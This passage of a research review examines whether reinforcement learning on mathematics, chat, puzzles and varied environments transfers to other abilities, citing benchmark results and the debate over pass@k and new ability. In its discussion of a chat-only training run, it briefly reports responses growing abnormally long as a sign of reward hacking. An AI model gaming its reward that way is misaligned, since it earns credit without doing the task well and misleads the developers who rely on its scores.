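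A company can train a model on both mathematics and chat. A model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and then on chat scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. Training on chat first was riskier, because the later mathematics training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2.

### Why other studies reached different conclusions

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, conclude that training only on problems with checkable answers does not transfer effectively to broader tasks. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and science alone and another on a mixture that included chat. The first version scored 71.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 84.8 for the second. Their MATH500 scores were closer, at 86.8 and 87.8 respectively.

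These results are close to those of Yin and colleagues, who tested the same base model and found that its Arena-Hard score rose from 45.6 to 69.0 with mathematics training and to 85.1 with chat training. The match is partly luck, because the judges and settings differed. Zeng and colleagues don't give the starting model's score in this comparison, which makes training on checkable problems look less useful for conversation than it probably was.

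The two teams got different results from training on chat alone. Zeng and colleagues stopped their run after about 150 steps because the responses had become abnormally long, a sign of reward hacking, and the model showed little useful reasoning. Yin and colleagues saw no such failure, but their whole run produced only about 61,000 responses, while Zeng's had produced about 102,000 when the abnormal growth began at around step 50. Yin and colleagues also capped responses at 3,072 tokens during training, whereas Zeng and colleagues gradually raised their overall limit to 24,576. The reward models differed too, and neither paper shows which difference mattered. Zeng and colleagues don't report a MATH500 score for the failed run, so their result doesn't directly contradict the finding that chat training can improve mathematics.

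Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, are more optimistic about mathematics training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, either rewarding correct answers or having it imitate a larger model's correct solutions.

| Test | What it covers | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
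| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Difficult programs | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval | Explicit instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, while imitation lowered most scores outside mathematics and science. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 published models. In their own experiment, imitation also changed the model's word choices far more than reinforcement learning did. When asked to write a resignation email, the imitation-trained model was much more likely to use words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", a habit from mathematics that doesn't help with an email. Some of its low scores probably reflect this change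 in style. For example, HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so a score of 2.3 means the model rarely gave a usable answer.

The paper summarises transfer with an index:

$$\text{transferability index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics tests}}$$

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting score, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. For tests that need little reasoning, the index after reinforcement learning was 29.3. Almost 90% of that came from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The IFEval score rose by less than a point.

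These tests also have short answers that software can grade, so they are a poor guide to open-ended conversation. Zeng and colleagues found that Huan's model scored 76.9 on Arena-Hard, 12.4 points below their own 14B model, which was also trained on chat. On WritingBench, which grades longer pieces of writing out of ten, Huan's model scored 1.2 and theirs scored 8.5. Practice on mathematics can therefore raise a model's scores on many short-answer tests and still leave it poor at writing.

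Huan's results also seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, who found that mathematics training harmed other subjects. Huan and colleagues started from a much larger base model that hadn't yet learned to reason at length, so it had more to gain. Hu's small DeepSeek model had already been trained to do so. Hu's study also tested more law and finance. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

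### Why the results may not hold for live feedback

Yin's chat experiment comes closest to how a company would learn from its users, but its prompts and reward were more orderly than live feedback. About a third of the chat prompts came from conversations that people had shared, and another third from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks. Each prompt led to a single response, so no user could complain, ask again or leave. The emotional conversations that drew many of Meta's heart reactions may also offer less practice in careful reasoning than Yin's prompts.

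The reward is a more important difference. Yin's reward model learned from a large set of human comparisons and may have favoured correct answers, whereas Meta's heart classifier was poor at judging facts. The finding that chat training improves mathematics therefore doesn't show whether training on hearts or thumbs would do the same, and Meta's published results from the heart experiment don't include mathematics tests.

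A company would also start from a model that has had extensive post-training, while most of these experiments started from base models or small instruction-tuned ones. A deployed model can already format and finish an answer, so the gain of 3 or 4 points for Llama is probably a better guide than the 8 points for Qwen. Even the Llama figure may be too high for a model with more training.

A company could test whether users' judgements explain a gain in mathematics by training three copies of its deployed model on the same user prompts. One copy would get its rewards from a model trained on careful comparisons, another would get them from a classifier trained on clicks, and the third would get random rewards. If the copy with random rewards improved as much at mathematics as the other two, users' judgements could not explain the gain.

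## What makes practice carry over, and whether more of it will suffice

Practice on one kind of task helps a model with some other tasks more than others, so an obvious remedy is to train it on many kinds. A company that fixes dozens of small failures already does this, and would like to know whether the variety itself makes the model reason better.

### More kinds of task

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Forge* that variety matters more than quantity. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning on up to ten optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities or fitting meetings into rooms. Valid answers earned more reward the closer they came to a standard algorithm's solution. They then tested the model on logic, mathematics, science and instruction following, using tests that included none of the training problems.

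| Training | Average on the five unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4 |
| One task (routes) | 51.5 to 52.9, depending on the mix and order of difficulty |
| Three tasks | 53.0 |
| Five tasks | 52.9 |
| Seven tasks | 53.1 |
| Ten tasks | 53.6 |
| Mathematics only | 53.9 |

The claim depends on a 0.6-point gap between ten tasks and three tasks with 3.3 times as much data each, which is too small to support it. The science test has only 198 questions, and six more correct answers would produce the whole gap. Changing the difficulty of the route problems changed the score by more than twice that gap. Ten tasks also did slightly worse than three on MATH500 and equally well on science, although the paper says the pattern holds on every test. One task produced up to 2.5 of the 3.2 points gained, so the results show that this kind of practice helps a little, whether or not it is varied.

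Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, found a clearer benefit. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base either on 20,000 problems that asked for a program or on 5,000 problems from each of four environments (sources of tasks, each with software that checks the answers). One environment asked for a program, and the other three asked the model to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a known output, or find an input that makes a test fail. The model trained on the mixture did better on mathematics tests. On programming, it did slightly worse with one attempt per problem but better with ten.

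Adding more problems of the same kind had achieved little, since performance levelled off early with both 25,000 and 81,000 real programming problems. But the experiment doesn't show that variety caused the improvement in mathematics. Predicting a program's output means working through calculations to a short answer, much like solving a mathematics problem, so training on that environment alone might have improved mathematics as much as training on all four.

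In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 85 simulated services, in areas such as travel, finance and shopping, to train agents that use tools. Performance on a tool-use test rose as they trained on 50, 75 and then all 85 services. They report diminishing returns because the last step helped less than the one before it. However, the last step added 10 services and the one before it added 25, so one would expect a smaller gain even if every service were equally useful.

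The number of environments may also be the wrong measure. The same study compared several 8B models. One that other researchers had trained on 526 environments averaged 28.7 across four tool-use tests, slightly below the untrained model's 29.2, while the model trained on 85 environments averaged 33.4. The training methods also differed, but a large number of environments doesn't guarantee a good result.

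### Chaining tasks together

A developer can combine its existing environments instead of building more. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RACES that joins two tasks whenever one's output can serve as the other's input.

Suppose there are three simple tasks: sort a list of numbers, drop its first number, and add the numbers up. Starting from 8, 5, 3, sorting gives 3, 5, 8, dropping the first number gives 5, 8, and adding gives 13. RACES can turn such a chain into several kinds of problem:

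- The model gets the tasks in order and has to give every intermediate result. Its reward is the share of steps it completes before its first mistake, so an error at the second step here would earn one third.
- The model gets the starting list, the final answer and the tasks in random order, and has to find an order that works. Dropping the first number before sorting would give 8 instead of 13.
- The model gets extra tasks as decoys, such as doubling every number, and has to choose which tasks to use as well as their order.

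A fourth kind puts several unrelated problems into one prompt. A program can check all of these, because it can run the chain itself.

Xiang and colleagues trained models on 300 environments, either separately or in combination, and tested them on programming, puzzles, long documents, instruction following and competition mathematics. Training on separate environments raised a 14B DeepSeek model's average score from 48.2 to 48.8, while training on combined ones raised it to 51.3. Qwen3-14B's average rose from 58.8 to 60.1 with separate environments and to 61.1 with combined ones. Combining 50 environments worked slightly better than using all 300 separately, averaging 50.8 against 50.4 for a 4B model and 50.2 against 48.8 for the DeepSeek model.

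Both versions trained on the same number of problems, but each combined problem contained between 2 and 12 tasks, so part of the gain from combining tasks may come from more practice per problem. Still, the 4B model trained on separate tasks peaked early, while the one trained on combined tasks kept improving, which suggests that more practice on separate tasks would not have closed the gap.

Other experiments suggest why combination might matter. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised pairs of mathematical skills separately often scored above 69 per cent on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's chains from two parts to between three and five, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the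 model had all the separate skills. Earlier work cited in the paper found otherwise, so the examples may not always be necessary.

Training on combined tasks seems to help with both longer combinations and the separate skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems to the training raised a 4B model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3 to 69.4 per cent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising those skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks. A company that wants its model to handle the leap-year question should therefore include some longer requests in the training data, such as working out the cost of a hotel stay from its dates, nightly price and tax.

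### Richer rules

The structure of the practice problems can matter even when their subject and format stay the same. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses generated logic puzzles with made-up words. In each puzzle, a model reads a list of facts and rules and picks which one of four statements follows from them. The researchers could vary the number of proof steps and the kinds of rule separately.

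The simplest puzzles used only "if–then" rules. Four more levels added "and", "not", "or" and finally "for all", as in "anyone who is a cat is a mammal". The team trained Qwen3-4B at each level and evaluated it on eight mathematics and science tests.

The simplest puzzles raised the average score by 0.49 points and the richest by 8.10, even though their proofs were of similar length. The richest puzzles also took longer to learn, so the team compared models after about 100 training steps each and found gains of 2.32 and 6.33 points. With more training, the average levelled off at around 52 on the simple puzzles, while the richest raised it from 49.39 to 60.05.

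This is some of the best evidence that the content of practice affects how far it carries over. Only the rules changed between levels, so better formatting can't easily explain the pattern. The team also reports that training with rewards unrelated to correctness did not reproduce the gains.

Longer proofs were also more expensive to learn. The number of training steps *T* needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy grew with proof depth *D* as

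$$T \propto D^{\gamma}$$

with γ rising from 1.05 for the simplest rules to 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubled the cost with simple rules and multiplied it by six with rich ones. The skill also had a limit. Models could solve puzzles somewhat deeper than those they had practised on, but at about three times the practised depth they were guessing.

### Checking, backtracking and subgoals

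Logic puzzles and mathematics problems share few facts, so whatever carries over between them is probably a way of working. The best-known experiment on this is reported in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. *Cognitive Behaviors* compared Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target from given numbers, such as 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similar low level, but after identical reinforcement learning Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent.

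Before training, Qwen checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target much more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, so it had little to strengthen in Llama. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen after the preliminary fine-tuning described earlier supplied the missing behaviours.

The researchers also fine-tuned on examples that showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers, and these worked just as well as correct ones. When they replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent. Therefore, neither correct solutions nor longer responses can explain the improvement.

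When the examples showed all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking, while subgoals and working backwards became less common. Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and just tried one combination after another. It was still testing each answer, so counting written checks would have made the habit appear to fade.

This kind of trial and error works particularly well in Countdown because a player can see at once whether an attempt has hit the target, whereas a model writing a condolence letter has no such test. The experiment shows that certain habits help a model learn from practice on a checkable task, but it didn't test whether a model that learns them on Countdown uses them elsewhere.

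Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on the number game Countdown reused parts of solutions they had learned. The models could solve problems with more numbers than they had practised on, and problems whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. But the carry-over was uneven within this one game, as the models remained unreliable on some structures even when the solutions were no deeper than others they could find.

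### Does practice add ability or make it more reliable?

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model sometimes does, it may never teach the model anything new. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The resulting score is called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

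$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The table shows an invented test with two problems.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training has made the model five times as likely to answer correctly on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B.

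Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32B starting model was ahead by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. The researchers also read the starting model's successful attempts at the 25 hardest school problems it solved. They found at least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of them, so the starting models were not just guessing.

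Yue and colleagues concluded that the training methods of the time mostly made existing abilities more reliable, while imitating a stronger model could add new ones. They limited this conclusion to those methods and suggested that longer training or practice with interactive tasks might also add new abilities.

An early reply came from ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that longer training expanded what a model could solve on letter puzzles from Reasoning Gym, where the starting model did poorly. The related *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a 1.5B model improved by 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles, 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 13.9 per cent in programming. But gains in average scores can't settle the dispute, because a model that only became more reliable would also score higher.

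*Spurious Rewards*, a second 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, raised doubts about whether some models were learning from the reward at all. According to a review of the debate, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards mostly vanished on the 2025 AIME exam.

Leaked test questions probably explain part of this. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers point to a detail of the training algorithm that strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, such as reasoning in code. According to the review, the question is still open. Either way, correct rewards can still matter, as they did for the gains from logic puzzles.

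Work from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement, and some of it supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after training, and found that the untrained model also solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. The problems were not very difficult, since the untrained model's success rate on a single attempt was 23.5 per cent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. If the test had 30 problems, like one year's two AIME exams combined, the fall in pass@64 amounts to one problem.

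Other results suggest that the loss of breadth depends on the training method. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the objective, and in most of its experiments the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model even with very many attempts. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared rewards for completing the task with training that only made the model's already likely answers likelier. The second method brought limited gains in mathematics, so the task reward must do more than make likely answers likelier.

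*KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, makes a stronger claim. Its trained model did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen, and it solved some problems that the starting model had failed sixteen times. But sixteen attempts are too few to show that an ability is new. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will fail sixteen times in a row in 72 per cent of cases, and the crossovers that Yue and colleagues saw often came at more than sixteen attempts.

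The strongest evidence for new ability comes from a small artificial setting. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single replacements, then began to merge several into one step and to carry out independent ones together. It solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. This happened only if pretraining had already taught it to organise single replacements into procedures.

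Both sides can therefore be right about different cases. The new procedures in this experiment combined old parts, and short training on familiar mathematics may leave little to combine. There is also no sharp line between new and old solutions, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability and would eventually produce almost any proof if it had unlimited attempts. "New" can only mean that the starting model would almost never have found the solution within a realistic number of attempts.

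For a chat company, reliability is valuable in itself, because a user normally sees only one answer. A loss of breadth would matter more in the next round of training, because reinforcement learning can't reward an approach that the model no longer uses.

### Will more environments be enough?

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, argues that training across thousands of varied environments should produce a model that adapts quickly to unfamiliar tasks. The argument rests on a comparison with language models. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 showed that a model trained on enough varied text could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Mechanize argues that reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, where models practise in a narrow set of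 environments and struggle outside them.

Mechanize also estimates how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years at five minutes each. Mechanize thinks a comparable breakthrough in reinforcement learning might need tasks equivalent to about 10,000 years of human work. It proposes to get many of these tasks by having models rebuild existing software from a description, since a program can compare the copy with the original.

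Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that more practice will suffice. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise far worse than people and compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career and thinks today's models resemble the first. Developers also take ideas for training environments from the tests they want to do well on, which would explain why models can score highly and still make basic mistakes in use.

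Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) treats the growing trade in environments as a sign of this weakness. Developers pay for models to practise using a web browser or building a financial model in a spreadsheet, but people don't have to rehearse every program they might use at work. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, human-like AI is further away than many developers say.

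The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mechanize's claim is about what enough practice would achieve, while Sutskever and Patel are mainly concerned with how much practice models need. A model could need thousands of times more practice than a person and still gain broad skills, as language models did with text. Patel's dilemma also leaves out a middle case, in which practice across many environments teaches a model to learn on the job.

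The analogy with text is imperfect because people had already written the text that GPT-3 learned from, on nearly every subject, whereas somebody has to build each environment and decide how to score it. Tasks that are easy to score will be over-represented. Rebuilding software, for example, would give a model long, varied practice in programming, but little in judging whether a user needs advice or sympathy.

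None of the experiments on variety can settle the argument, because they used small models and at most a few hundred environments. Their results are only mildly encouraging for Mechanize. Going from 50 to 300 separate environments raised the score of Xiang's 4B model from 50.2 to 50.4. With combined tasks, the same increase raised it from 50.8 to 51.9, so extra environments may be more useful when a model has to combine them. A proper test would keep the total amount of practice fixed, increase the number of environments from tens to tens of thousands, and measure how quickly the model learns tasks unlike any it practised on.

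### What frontier models show

The leading models of late 2026 can do things that few people expected from such training. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) showed that its general-purpose models can design proteins, usually a job for specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

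These results rule out the simplest sceptical explanation for the mathematics, that the answers had leaked, because nobody had solved the problems and there was no published solution to recall. They also make it hard to argue that models only repeat familiar procedures on familiar questions.

It is much less clear why the models can do this. OpenAI has not published a full list of the tasks its models practised on, so nobody outside the company can tell whether their skill at protein design carried over from mathematics and programming or came from practising biology directly. Better pretraining, larger models, longer reasoning and more attempts per problem could each explain part of the progress. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to release results for versions of the same model trained without particular kinds of practice, as academic researchers do with small models.

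The mathematics results don't settle the dispute over new ability either. A success rate of about 9 per cent on open problems is remarkable, but we can't tell how much reinforcement learning added without the starting model's results on the same problems. Mathematics is also the field where practice should work best, because problems are plentiful, software can check many of the answers and proofs, and little is lost when a researcher discards a failed attempt.

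Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. One would expect this if practice carries over mainly to tasks with a similar structure. If skill spread freely from mathematics to everything else, the gap should be shrinking. Part of the gap may be due to measurement, since progress is harder to see where people disagree about what a good answer is. But this disagreement also makes training harder, because developers can't reliably reward better answers if they can't reliably recognise them. Much of what people ask a chat model for is open-ended, including advice, explanations and personal writing.
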